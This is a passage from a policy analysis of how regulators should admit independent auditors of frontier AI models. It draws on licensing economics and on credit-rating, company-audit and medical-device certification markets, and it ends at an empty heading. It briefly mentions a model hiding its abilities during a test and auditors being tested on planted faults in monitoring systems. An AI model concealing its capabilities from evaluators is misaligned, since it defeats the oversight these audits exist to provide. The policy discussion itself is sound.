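An evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk concerned, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the skills and experience to evaluate models. It also needs appropriate information security and must agree to protect confidential business information. These requirements apply to one risk at a time, so a firm that knows only cybersecurity could qualify for the cybersecurity tests. The experience requirement is harder for a new firm to meet. The developer would decide whether the work of the firm's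 founders at previous employers counts.

The Code allows a developer to skip the outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a model the developer has already assessed. The other is when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite looking early and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the developer can still release the model, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable.

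A public call would be an improvement for newcomers, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have issued one before choosing its embedded evaluators. Four weeks is long enough to apply but far too short to hire staff or build secure systems, so a firm would have to be almost ready beforehand. The Code gives the call only as an example of a reasonable search, so a developer might comply by contacting a few incumbents instead.

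The second exception gives a developer that wants to avoid an outside evaluation an incentive to set security conditions so demanding that nobody meets them. The Commission could question whether the search was genuine, but only by examining the rejected applications. If developers had to give written reasons for each rejection, this would be easier, and new firms would learn what to fix.

The Code offers newcomers another route after a model's release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models, and to publish criteria for judging applications. An unknown firm can therefore apply without waiting to be invited. The firm would see less than an embedded assessor and might earn nothing, but it could build a record of useful findings.

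### California's recommendations of November 2026

California may soon combine designation with a duty to buy audits. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both new laws and asked a group of experts for further recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting report on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency, which will designate IVOs under SB 813, prepared the report with four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies the design of regulatory systems for AI.

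California's proposal recommends compulsory independent testing throughout the training, development and deployment of models. Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. If it did, developers would lose their last chance to exclude a licensed newcomer.

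None of this is binding yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January.

Continuous assessment would create far more work for auditors than a voluntary scheme, but an IVO that must write its own testing procedures and monitor a developer all year needs more staff than one that does a single audit. The ten-person security firm would probably need a specialist licence or a larger partner.

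The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. If auditors could use CalCompute cheaply, newcomers would save on one of their larger costs. But the surcharge would make commercial auditors slightly more expensive to hire, while adding nothing to the cost of METR's evaluations, which are free to developers.

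## How high should the admission threshold be?

California's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write its criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and it could err by admitting incompetent auditors or by refusing competent ones. An incompetent auditor may miss a dangerous flaw, leak a developer's secrets or give the public false confidence. Refusing a competent one leaves developers with less choice and may deprive the field of a skill that nobody else has. With any given test, a higher admission threshold lets in fewer incompetent firms but also turns away more competent ones.

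Officials will probably worry more about approving bad auditors than about rejecting good ones. If an approved auditor misses a flaw and someone gets hurt, people will ask who approved the auditor. If the agency wrongly rejects a ten-person security firm, only the firm is likely to notice, and nobody will learn what it would have found. So even officials with no stake in the market have a reason to set the threshold too high.

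### When a minimum standard helps

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) analyzes markets in which sellers know how good their work is but buyers don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good audit is worth $800,000 to a client and costs the auditor $600,000, including what its staff could earn elsewhere. A bad audit is worth $200,000 and costs $100,000. If half of all auditors are good and clients can't tell which, a client will pay at most the average value, $500,000. Good auditors can't cover their costs at that fee, so they leave. Only bad auditors remain, and clients will then pay at most $200,000. A minimum standard that kept bad auditors out would let good ones charge enough to stay.

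Leland's model has a whole range of quality, from 0 to 1, with sellers spread evenly along it. The blog Healthcare Economist works through the algebra. Better sellers have better options elsewhere, so at any price the best ones stay out. If the best seller still in the market has quality *q* and the minimum standard is *L*, then:

number of sellers = *q* − *L*

average quality = (*q* + *L*) / 2

Without a standard, the lowest quality on the market, *L*, is zero. If the highest quality, *q*, is 0.6, average quality is 0.3. A standard of 0.2 removes the worst sellers and raises the average, so buyers will pay more, which attracts some better sellers. If *q* rises to 0.7, average quality rises to 0.45 while the number of sellers falls from 0.6 to 0.5. In this model a small minimum standard is always better than none. But as the standard rises, buyers lose more from the shrinking supply, and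 this loss eventually outweighs the gain in quality.

Standards help most when buyers care a lot about quality, when they would buy nearly as much at a higher price, and when good work costs little more to supply than bad work. Frontier AI audits meet only some of these conditions. If a law requires audits, developers have to buy them whatever the price. But good audits cost far more to supply than bad ones, and the public cares more about quality than the developers who pay for the audits do.

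In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger found that Leland's case for licensing depends on his assumption that better sellers give up more by staying in the market. If they give up less, licensing isn't always desirable. Leland's assumption seems right for frontier AI, because the best auditors are the people developers most want to hire.

The economist Jonathan Berk raises a stronger objection to standards in an interview about his research (Stanford GSB, 2018). He argues that prices already fall when a market contains charlatans, which compensates buyers for the risk of hiring one. Standards force the charlatans out, but they also reduce competition and raise prices, which can leave buyers worse off. This argument is weaker for frontier AI audits, because a low fee compensates the developer for a bad audit but not the people an unsafe model harms.

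Leland also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Existing members already meet the standard, so they lose little by raising it, and keeping others out lets them charge more. Buyers then pay higher fees and buy less work than they otherwise would. Established AI evaluators may not intend to keep others out, but people tend to think the skills they have are the essential ones. Officials should consult them because writing the criteria requires their expertise, but that need doesn't justify letting them decide.

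### Twenty applicants

The size of the two errors depends on how well the test separates good firms from bad ones. In this invented example, 20 firms apply and eight are competent. The numbers are averages, so they include fractions of a firm.

| Threshold | Competent firms admitted | Other firms admitted | Competent share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: passes 90% of competent firms and 40% of the rest | 7.2 | 4.8 | 60% |
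| High: passes 50% of competent firms and 5% of the rest | 4.0 | 0.6 | 87% |
| Low, then a supervised first audit that passes 90% of competent firms and 20% of the rest | 6.5 | 1.0 | 87% |

The high threshold gives a much more reliable list than the low one but excludes half of the competent firms. Adding a supervised first audit to the low threshold gives a list as reliable as the high threshold's, with 2.5 more competent firms and about 0.4 more incompetent ones. This design is the better choice unless an incompetent auditor does about seven times as much harm as a competent one does good.

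The example assumes that a firm is either competent or not, that officials know the pass rates, and that the threshold doesn't change who applies. It also assumes that the supervised audit catches weaknesses that the initial test missed. If the incompetent firms that got through are good at looking competent, the supervised audit might pass 40% of them instead of 20%. The competent share would then drop to 77%.

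The right threshold also depends heavily on the share of applicants who are competent. If 16 of the 20 were competent, 90% of the firms that passed the low threshold would be competent even without a supervised audit. Nobody knows what that share is among would-be frontier AI auditors.

Supervised audits also need developers to take part. Twelve firms pass the low threshold, so six developers that each bought one audit a year would need two years to try them all, and established auditors would get no work in the meantime. Supervisors cost money as well. When the market has room for only two or three firms, most of those that pass won't survive. Admitting more firms still gives developers a better choice, and a replacement when one auditor has a conflict of interest.

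### What a threshold can measure

| What an applicant must show | What officials learn | Who can't get in |
|---|---|---|
| Past frontier AI audits | It has done this work before | Almost everyone except today's auditors |
| Staff credentials | Its people have passed a course or exam | Self-taught experts and firms that can't afford certified staff |
| Size | It can staff a long audit and survive a bad year | Small specialists |
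| Independence | It has less reason to please the client | Firms that live on developers' fees |
| Security | It can probably protect secrets | Firms that can't pay for secure systems |
| Results on blind test cases | It can find problems without knowing where they are | Firms that miss too many |

Requiring past frontier AI audits for admission would shut out new firms, because a firm can't do an audit until it is admitted. Only existing auditors could qualify, and the list would shrink whenever one of them closed. The rule wouldn't guarantee quality either, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a past audit was any good. Officials could instead accept other evidence of experience, such as audits the founders did at previous employers, related work like security tests for banks, or published tests of publicly available models.

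Staff credentials would be easier for a newcomer to get if good ones existed. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, modelled on an existing certificate in AI governance. A firm's designation would depend on its staff renewing their certificates regularly. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found the quality of existing AI assurance certificates hard to judge. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. Assurance firms mostly trained auditors themselves because relevant courses were expensive or of little practical use. A rule requiring today's certificates would therefore show little about auditors beyond whether they had paid for a course.

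An auditor's size is a poor measure of its competence. A minimum of 50 full-time staff would exclude METR, while a large consulting company could pass without employing anyone who understands how developers train models.

Independence rules can be strict without burdening small firms much. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family hold direct equity. They would also bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A subtler problem is that many evaluators and developers' employees know each other socially and think alike about AI risk. If people from this circle judged applications, they might mistake an unfamiliar method for a bad one.

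Security is the one measure on which officials should be strict from the start. An auditor can improve its methods after a poor first audit, but nobody can take back stolen model weights. The security requirement can still be lower for auditors that work only on the developer's premises and hold few of its secrets.

Blind tests come closest to measuring how well evaluators normally perform. Forensic laboratories already use proficiency tests to see how well their staff analyse evidence. Kalkar and colleagues propose testing AI evaluators the same way and, where possible, hiding test cases in their ordinary work so that they can't make a special effort on them. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the organisations that run proficiency tests.

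For a security auditor, the test might be a copy of a monitoring system with several faults planted in it. Suppose a competent auditor finds each fault 80% of the time and an incompetent one 30% of the time. If there are three faults and the pass mark is two, an auditor that finds each fault with probability *p* passes with probability:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

That gives the competent auditor a 90% chance of passing and the incompetent one a 22% chance, almost the same as with the supervised audit in the earlier example. With ten faults and a pass mark of six, the chances are 97% and 5%. The longer test would keep out as many incompetent firms as the high threshold in that example, but would turn away hardly any competent ones.

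Real tests would do worse than this, because the calculation treats the faults as equally hard to find and assumes that finding one doesn't help with the next. Planted faults are also ones that somebody has already thought of, while a frontier AI audit is partly a search for new ones. Someone would have to keep building fresh cases, as with benchmarks. Developers could help by supplying real faults they have fixed but never made public.

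### Making entry cheaper without lowering the standard

A designation body can reduce the cost of applying without accepting worse auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose scaling the paperwork to the size of the firm. A small IVO could use detailed written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations to prove that it manages quality, whereas a large one might need a compliance department. The ten-person security firm would save at least one salary, a tenth of its payroll.

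Kalkar and colleagues would also designate each independent verification organisation (IVO) for particular kinds of work, so a specialist would only have to qualify in its own field. An IVO approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms, for example, would have no authority to test a model's hacking ability. The public could wrongly assume from an official designation that the IVO had checked everything, so each finding would be limited to the system and uses it examined.

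Kalkar and colleagues would allow consortia and subcontractors for wider audits, as long as one lead organisation remains accountable. A newcomer could then start by working under a lead that already meets the full requirements, though leads may prefer partners they already know because they have to answer for a newcomer's mistakes.

Provisional status would turn the supervised first audit into a formal stage. The security firm might receive approval for one security audit, or for a year, with limited access and someone checking its work. An established auditor should not be the supervisor, because it would be deciding whether to let in a rival. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute would be a better choice if it had the staff. There is also a risk that no developer agrees to be a new firm's first client. Provisional firms would then never get the audit they needed for full status,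 and the rule would keep them out just as a requirement for past audits would. A duty on each developer to host one provisional auditor every few years would prevent this.

Reviews after admission make a lower threshold safer. Kalkar and colleagues would have the designation body check a random selection of audits, those with the most at stake, and any that attract credible complaints. It could accept the work, ask for corrections or find it materially deficient. An IVO would get a deadline to fix minor problems, while one that reached unsupported conclusions would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from taking new work and could end its designation.

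Having to repeat part of an audit could ruin a small firm. If repeating part of a $500,000 audit cost $100,000, a large consulting company could easily absorb the expense, but a small security firm might not have the money. Officials could reduce the risk by reviewing a newcomer's plan and early evidence during its first audit, while mistakes are cheaper to fix.

An appeal is the best remedy when a competent firm is refused. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, an American nonprofit that accredits engineering and computing degrees, which publishes its criteria, uses expert reviewers, reassesses programmes periodically and has a formal appeals procedure. A refused auditor would need written reasons and a chance to reapply soon, because a firm with few other clients can't wait years for the next round. Kalkar and colleagues also want time-limited grants for proficiency tests, training and reusable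 methods. The people awarding the grants would have no say over designation.

### Existing standards and the UK's decision to wait

Officials who need criteria quickly may turn to an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and processes a company uses to control its AI. It adds AI-specific rules to an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems.

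The standard covers conflicts of interest, liability, technical competence, and how staff demonstrate knowledge and experience. It also covers outside experts and outsourcing, which matters to small firms that can't employ every specialist, and an annex explains how to calculate how long an audit should take. ISO/IEC states that accreditation bodies can use the standard to assess whether a certifier's staff meet minimum competence requirements.

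Kalkar and colleagues suggest drawing on ISO/IEC 42006, and a designation body could borrow much of it. A certifier that meets the standard should be able to check whether a developer has a sound process for managing risk, but it may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Making this an entry requirement for all frontier AI auditors would favour established certification companies and could shut out groups that are better at testing models. The standard makes more sense as a requirement for governance audits alone.

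Early accreditation of AI certifiers suggests that a high threshold would benefit established, international firms. UKAS has been accrediting organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. Its early participants included TÜV UK, part of a long-established testing and certification group. Another 12 organisations were applying in a second round, many of them with operations around the world.

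The UK government considered accreditation for the whole AI assurance market and decided it was too early. Its roadmap compares three ways to raise quality: certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes that firms use, or accredit the firms themselves. The government chose to start with individuals because it judged the market "not yet mature enough" to benefit fully from the other two.

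The government thought accreditation would give good firms a mark of credibility, list them in an official directory for clients, and help them sell abroad. These benefits would be worth more to a new firm than to a well-known one. But assurance firms offer such varied services that it would be difficult to write requirements that suited all of them, and few standards existed to accredit them against.

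The concerns it raised about certifying processes apply equally to a high admission threshold. Certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the expense. Certification could also suggest agreement on best practice where none exists. And because a certified process is hard to change, firms might keep using outdated methods that officials had approved. Some of the assurance professionals Groves and colleagues interviewed similarly complained that standards often limit what they can examine.

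Frontier AI auditing is a much smaller field than the UK's AI assurance market, which has 524 companies. Requirements would be easier to write for ten or twenty auditors of the same few developers than for all of those companies, so the objection about variety is weaker for frontier auditing. The objection about missing standards is stronger, because frontier models change faster than most of the AI that those companies assess.

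Progress since then has been slow. A consortium chaired by BCS, the UK's professional body for IT, is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year, and to map what information auditors need. techUK, the technology trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that auditing is the likely starting point for a future certificate. In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, there was still no agreed list of the skills an assurance professional needs. A government that waited for the profession to agree on this list before admitting any auditors could wait for years, and developers would go on choosing auditors by reputation.

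### If nobody has validated the tests

The most serious objection to any threshold is that nobody has shown how to measure an auditor's competence. Kalkar and colleagues accept that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. They also note that an evaluator can apply a method perfectly and still be wrong, because the method may not support the conclusion. For example, an auditor might run a benchmark flawlessly even though results on that benchmark are weak evidence of real danger.

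This objection is much stronger against a high threshold than a low one. Suppose the test is worthless and, among the same 20 applicants, passes half of the competent firms and half of the incompetent ones. It admits four competent firms and six incompetent ones, so the competent share stays at 40%, but half of the competent firms are excluded. Making the test harder would exclude more of the competent firms without raising that share.

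Kalkar and colleagues therefore want designation to begin with what officials can check now: technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality management. Officials would require validated methods later, as research produced them. Until then, if an IVO were asked a question that no reliable method can answer, it would have to say so in its report. Shared test materials from public research bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would help newcomers in particular, since they have fewer methods of their own.

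Adding requirements over time would give early entrants an advantage unrelated to skill, because firms admitted in the first year would face an easier test than firms admitted in the fifth. Officials could remove most of that advantage by applying each new requirement to existing IVOs at their next review.

Starting with a low threshold can also produce the missing evidence. The designation body could give every applicant a blind test, provisionally admit all but the clearly unfit, and later have someone repeat parts of their audits. After a few years it could see whether firms with high scores had missed fewer problems. It could then raise the pass mark with some confidence if they had, or drop the test if the scores predicted nothing. A strict test from the first day would not show this, because the body could not see how the firms it refused would have performed.

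The data would build up slowly with so few auditors. Twelve firms doing one audit each would give only 12 results, and one unlucky miss could make a good firm look bad. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. Pooling results from several countries would also help if their tests were similar enough to compare.

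## Did new entry rules open other concentrated assurance markets?

Even if an agency admits capable auditors, clients may not hire them. The rules have changed in three older assurance markets. The United States made it easier for credit rating agencies to get official recognition, and the EU and the UK required large companies to reconsider their choice of auditor periodically. In both markets, smaller firms won some business but little of the most valuable work. For medical devices, the EU instead made every certifier requalify under stricter rules, and so few did so in time that it had to postpone its deadlines.

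### Credit rating agencies in the United States

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in a rule on how much capital brokers must hold, but it counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized" agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* explains that no law or regulation defined the term. An agency that wanted recognition asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff promised not to recommend enforcement action against brokers who relied on the agency's ratings.

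Under this system, an agency had to be well known before the SEC would recognise it, but it was hard to become well known without recognition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agency Regulatory Reform*, critics said this kept other agencies out of the more profitable parts of the industry. The SEC also had no deadline for making a decision. Egan-Jones, a small agency paid mainly by investors, first applied in 1998 and was still waiting in 2006. By then the SEC had recognised nine agencies, but four had merged into Fitch, leaving Moody's, S&P, Fitch, DBRS and A.M. Best.

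Congress replaced the letters with formal registration in the *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006*. The SEC has 90 days to register an applicant or start proceedings on whether to refuse it, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. It can refuse an agency that lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity, but it has no power over an agency's methods. SEC registration is therefore stricter than an open list like California's registry of AI auditors, but it is weaker evidence of competence than designation would be.

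The Act still favoured agencies that were already recognised. A new applicant generally needs statements from at least ten large investors who have used its ratings for three years. The law, as published by the SEC, exempts any agency that had received a no-action letter before August 2006. A new AI auditor could not meet a similar rule, because there aren't ten frontier developers to vouch for it.

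The deadline helped. Egan-Jones won recognition in December 2007, nine years after it first applied. But a deadline doesn't guarantee a quick or favourable answer. In October 2025, the agency applied to regain the right to rate asset-backed securities and government bonds, which it had lost more than a decade earlier. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the agency had adequate financial and managerial resources. The SEC ordered a formal review with a deadline of 12 August, according to Egan-Jones (2026), and refused the application that day, ten months after it was filed. Corso (2026), in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*, reports that the SEC found inaccurate information in the application. A ten-person security firm with no other income might not survive that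 long a wait, though it would know when to expect an answer.

#### Twice as many agencies, but the same three leaders

By the end of 2024, ten agencies had registered, twice as many as the SEC recognised in 2006, but the three largest still dominated. A staff report from the SEC (2025) shows that S&P, Moody's and Fitch issued 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023. They earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023.

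The Act achieved less than even this small change suggests. DBRS and A.M. Best, which were recognized before the Act, account for more than half of the smaller agencies' 5.85% share. The five agencies that entered under the Act hold only about 2.4% of ratings between them. One of these, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), entered by buying an agency that had already registered.

The overall figure also hides large differences between kinds of debt, because government bonds make up more than three-quarters of all ratings.

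| Kind of debt or issuer | Share of ratings held by the three largest agencies, end of 2023 | Most active smaller agency and its share |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 99% | KBRA, 0.6% |
| Banks and other financial institutions | 89% | DBRS, 6% |
| Companies | 86% | Egan-Jones, 7% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67% | DBRS, 23% |
| Insurers | 59% | A.M. Best, 33% |

The smaller agencies did best as specialists. A.M. Best has long concentrated on insurance and has more ratings outstanding there than any of the three leaders. Demotech has only three analysts and rates only insurers. It had rated them for decades before it registered in 2022, so registration gave official status to an existing business. For a small AI auditor, this supports designation by field and finding clients elsewhere before seeking designation.

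KBRA and DBRS also did well in asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans. Part of DBRS's share in the table comes from a change in how it classifies its ratings, but it also did well in new deals. In 2023, KBRA rated 63% by value of new US bonds backed by commercial mortgages, excluding those with government backing. That put it ahead of Moody's and S&P.

Issuers of these bonds usually hire more than one agency. The agencies' market shares in 2023 add up to about 240%, so on average about 2.4 agencies rated each dollar of debt. An issuer could therefore try KBRA without giving up a better-known agency. A frontier developer that buys only one audit has to choose between the incumbent and the newcomer. The American experience suggests that newcomers would do better if developers bought several narrower audits, or if two auditors worked on the same audit.

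The credit rating market gives less reason to expect new firms to replace incumbents. The SEC staff found that many investment managers' contracts and guidelines require ratings from particular agencies, often naming the three largest. Some bond indices have similar rules, and funds that track an index buy only the bonds in it. An issuer that hired an agency not named in these rules could find fewer buyers for its bonds, even if the agency's ratings were excellent. Registering with the SEC couldn't solve this problem for a new agency because investors had chosen which agencies to name.

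AI auditors could face the same problem. If insurers or government purchasing departments asked for an audit "by METR or equivalent", a newly designated firm would have to persuade each of them that it was equivalent. Officials could make this easier by asking for "any designated auditor" in their own contracts and encouraging insurers to do the same.

Running a smaller agency is also expensive. The seven smaller agencies employ 19% of the industry's analysts but earn only about 8% of its revenue. Differences in what they rate may explain some of the gap, but economies of scale probably matter too. The SEC acknowledged that new rules after the 2008 financial crisis added compliance costs and could create barriers to entry. It let smaller agencies adapt some requirements to their size. Even so, no agency applied to register in 2024.

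#### A rule that few AI auditors could meet

One SEC rule shows how badly a safeguard from a larger market could fit frontier AI. A credit rating agency may not issue or maintain a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. The rule is meant to keep an agency from depending too much on one client, but it also means that an agency funded entirely by clients who request ratings needs at least 11 of them.

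The SEC has sometimes made exceptions, including a temporary one for KBRA. In March 2026, it refused one to Egan-Jones, which said it had received an unexpectedly large order from an existing client. Egan-Jones (2026) complained that small firms naturally have more concentrated business and that the refusal would stifle competition. Egan-Jones has an obvious interest in making this argument, but an order of a given size does make up a larger share of a smaller firm's business.

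An auditor that works only for frontier developers could not comply with the rule, because even with six equal clients, each would supply nearly 17% of its revenue. A 10% limit would leave the market to large consulting companies and to nonprofits that take no fees. A limit for AI auditors would have to be much higher at first, perhaps combined with a requirement to disclose the income and extra checks on the auditor's work.

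Most of the differences between the two markets make entry harder for AI auditors. Rating agencies have thousands of potential clients, and investors can eventually compare their ratings with actual defaults. A new AI auditor has a few clients and no comparable record of who was right. If doubling the number of rating agencies took only a few percentage points from the three leaders, easier admission alone is unlikely to do much for AI auditors. (Whether the new agencies made ratings more lenient is a separate question.)

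### Company audit in the UK and the EU

Many small accounting firms were already legally entitled to audit large companies, but those companies preferred Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. In 2018, the Big Four audited 97% of the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market. Clients often stayed with the same firm for decades. Barclays, for example, had used PwC and its predecessors since 1896.

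Before 2014, EU law limited how long an individual partner could lead a company's audit, but not how long the company could keep the same audit firm. New rules that year limited this to ten years for companies whose finances matter to many people, such as listed companies, banks and insurers. Governments could allow 20 years if the company invited competing bids after ten, or 24 if it hired two firms to audit it jointly. The UK, then still a member, chose ten years with an extension to 20.

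The rules also protected smaller bidders. They voided contract terms that limited a company's choice to certain auditors, such as a bank's demand that a borrower use one of the Big Four. A company seeking bids could not exclude firms just because they earned less than 15% of the country's fees from such audits. The EU therefore dealt directly with one of the problems that held back small American rating agencies.

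#### Openings that went to the same four firms

Rotation made companies change auditors, but mostly from one Big Four firm to another. Barclays, for example, replaced PwC with KPMG. The FRC's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, found that 29 FTSE 350 companies switched auditor in 2024, all between Big Four firms. It was the second year in a row in which no company moved from the Big Four to a smaller firm.

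In 2018, Grant Thornton, one of the largest accounting firms outside the Big Four, said it would stop bidding for FTSE 350 audits because it rarely won. Bidding is expensive, so putting audits out to bid more often can hurt a firm that keeps losing. In a market with six AI developers, a ten-person security firm could spend much of its year preparing two unsuccessful bids.

Audit firms outside the Big Four increased their share of FTSE 350 audits from 6% in 2020 to 13% in 2024, mostly outside the very largest companies. IR Impact's *Big four accounting firms maintain hold on FTSE 100, finds FRC data* (2021) reported that smaller firms' share of audits in the FTSE 250 (the 250 largest companies after the FTSE 100) had risen from 4.8% to 7.6% in a year. The Big Four still audited every company in the FTSE 100.

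Some of the increase may not have come from winning clients. The FRC's update from the previous year put smaller firms' share at 11% in 2022 and 13% in 2023, yet no company left the Big Four for a smaller firm in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect switches agreed earlier. A smaller firm can also gain a FTSE 350 client when a company it already audits grows large enough to join the index.

Fees show the market's concentration more clearly than client numbers do. Smaller firms do 13% of FTSE 350 audits but earn only 2% of the fees. Companies in the index paid £1.37 billion for audits in 2024, an average of roughly £600,000 for each audit by a smaller firm and £4.4 million for each by the Big Four. Ten companies paid 31% of the total.

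Smaller firms did much better in the broader market that includes smaller listed companies, banks and insurers. Their share of these audits rose from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, though they earned only 9% of the fees. The Big Four had dropped some smaller and riskier clients, so other firms did not have to compete with them for all of this work. The FRC counted 40 firms active in this market in 2024, but only 16 did more than ten such audits, up from 14 the year before.

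The FRC thinks the larger challengers struggle because the Big Four have greater scale, deeper expertise and better access to investment. It still finds a gap in audit quality between the largest firms and the rest. Some companies limit their own choice of auditor by buying other services from firms that independence rules then bar from auditing them. AI developers could limit their choice in the same way if they hired every capable evaluator for extra testing.

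#### The remedy that Parliament never adopted

In April 2019, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed a stronger remedy, under which most FTSE 350 companies would have to appoint two auditors, at least one from outside the Big Four. Both would sign the opinion and share responsibility for it. It also wanted the Big Four to separate their audit and consulting work, and the regulator to supervise how companies chose their auditors.

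France had required joint audits of many large companies for decades. Mazars, a much smaller firm than any of the Big Four, audited the bank BNP Paribas alongside Deloitte and PwC. Companies in the UK objected that two auditors would cost more and that each might assume the other had checked something. Supporters replied that a smaller firm could never gain experience of auditing large companies unless one hired it without that experience.

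The government preferred a weaker version called managed shared audit. A Big Four firm could remain responsible for the opinion on the whole company, while a smaller firm audited a meaningful share of the company's subsidiaries. The smaller firm would gain experience without auditing a multinational alone. In 2022, the government said it would go ahead with managed shared audit, and it planned a reserve power to cap the Big Four's market share.

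The UK government that proposed the long-awaited audit reforms never passed them, and by February 2026 a later government had shelved them, AB magazine reports. The FRC still has no specific powers over competition. Instead, it has invited smaller firms to join a programme to improve their quality management. In return, they may face fewer formal inspections and lighter registration requirements in 2026 and 2027. This gives firms time to grow, but it would be a risky model for AI auditors, because a new auditor's first audits most need checking.

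The UK's experience is therefore evidence about rotation and open bidding, not about shared audits. For AI, rotation has the extra weakness that few clients would become available. If six developers had to change auditor every five years, about one would do so each year. In the earlier invented example, where three firms competed for six audits, each firm needed more than two clients to break even. A newcomer would need about two and a half years to get three clients, even if it won every opening.

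A rule that guaranteed newcomers even one client could make much more difference in frontier AI than in accounting, because frontier AI has so few developers to audit. A smaller accounting firm that wins one FTSE 350 client gains less than 0.3% of the market by number of clients, while an AI auditor that wins one of six developers gains almost 17%, along with experience that few rivals have.

Shared audits may also suit AI better than company accounts, because a specialist could audit one part without duplicating the lead auditor's work. Someone would still have to check for problems that span the parts, such as a monitoring fault that only matters when a model has a particular skill. AI also has no equivalent of the common accounting standards that help two firms agree on what each has checked. It would be sensible to start with a small trial with one developer, because neither British accounting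 nor current AI practice shows how well this would work.

### Medical-device certification in the EU

Companies generally need a certificate from a notified body to sell a medical device in the EU, except for the lowest-risk products. Most notified bodies are private organisations that national authorities have designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, much as a developer would hire a designated AI auditor.

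Around 80 notified bodies worked under the old EU directives in the early 2010s, and national authorities differed in how strictly they supervised them. Then a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, was found to have filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system. The EU tightened its checks in 2013, and the number of notified bodies fell below 60 over the next few years.

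Regulation 2017/745 went further by making even the most experienced bodies apply again. The national authority and a team of experts from the European Commission and other member states now assess each applicant together. Applicants need more clinical expertise on their own staff, stronger safeguards for independence, and proof of competence for each type of device they want to certify.

Applications opened in November 2017, but no body qualified until January 2019, when BSI received its designation. TÜV SÜD was second, in May. Both were among the largest bodies, and their size and experience probably helped, since they could spare staff to prepare a long application while other staff kept serving clients. Only 20 bodies had qualified when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By the end of 2022, 36 had qualified.

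#### The queue for certificates

Manufacturers meanwhile needed new certificates for devices they were already selling. When the Commission proposed an extension in January 2023, it reported that notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications and issued just under 2,000 certificates by October 2022. Roughly 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. At their current pace, notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by May 2024.

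Hospitals could have lost access to devices that nobody had found to be unsafe. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline for passing its stricter assessment to the end of 2027 for most of the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by that September. The extension kept products available, but it also let devices that had never passed the stricter assessment stay on sale for several more years.

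The stricter designation rules were only one cause of the queue. The regulation also required more clinical evidence for many devices, and certificates for some products that had not needed them before. Many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete documents. Even if all the old notified bodies had qualified on the first day, each certificate would have taken longer than before.

The number of designated bodies later rose to about 50, most of which had also worked under the old directives. The higher threshold mainly delayed existing certifiers and seems to have brought in few new ones. Some bodies never returned, and perhaps some of them should not have. But the EU had set the deadline for certificates before it knew how long designation would take.

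Once a notified body qualified, it had little trouble finding clients, because manufacturers had to have certificates and there were too few bodies to meet demand. Some smaller manufacturers struggled to find one that would take them. In the UK, by contrast, smaller accounting firms could legally audit large companies but rarely got the chance. A shortage can help new firms more than an official endorsement can, but it is a harmful way to help them.

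#### Could AI auditing get stuck in the same way?

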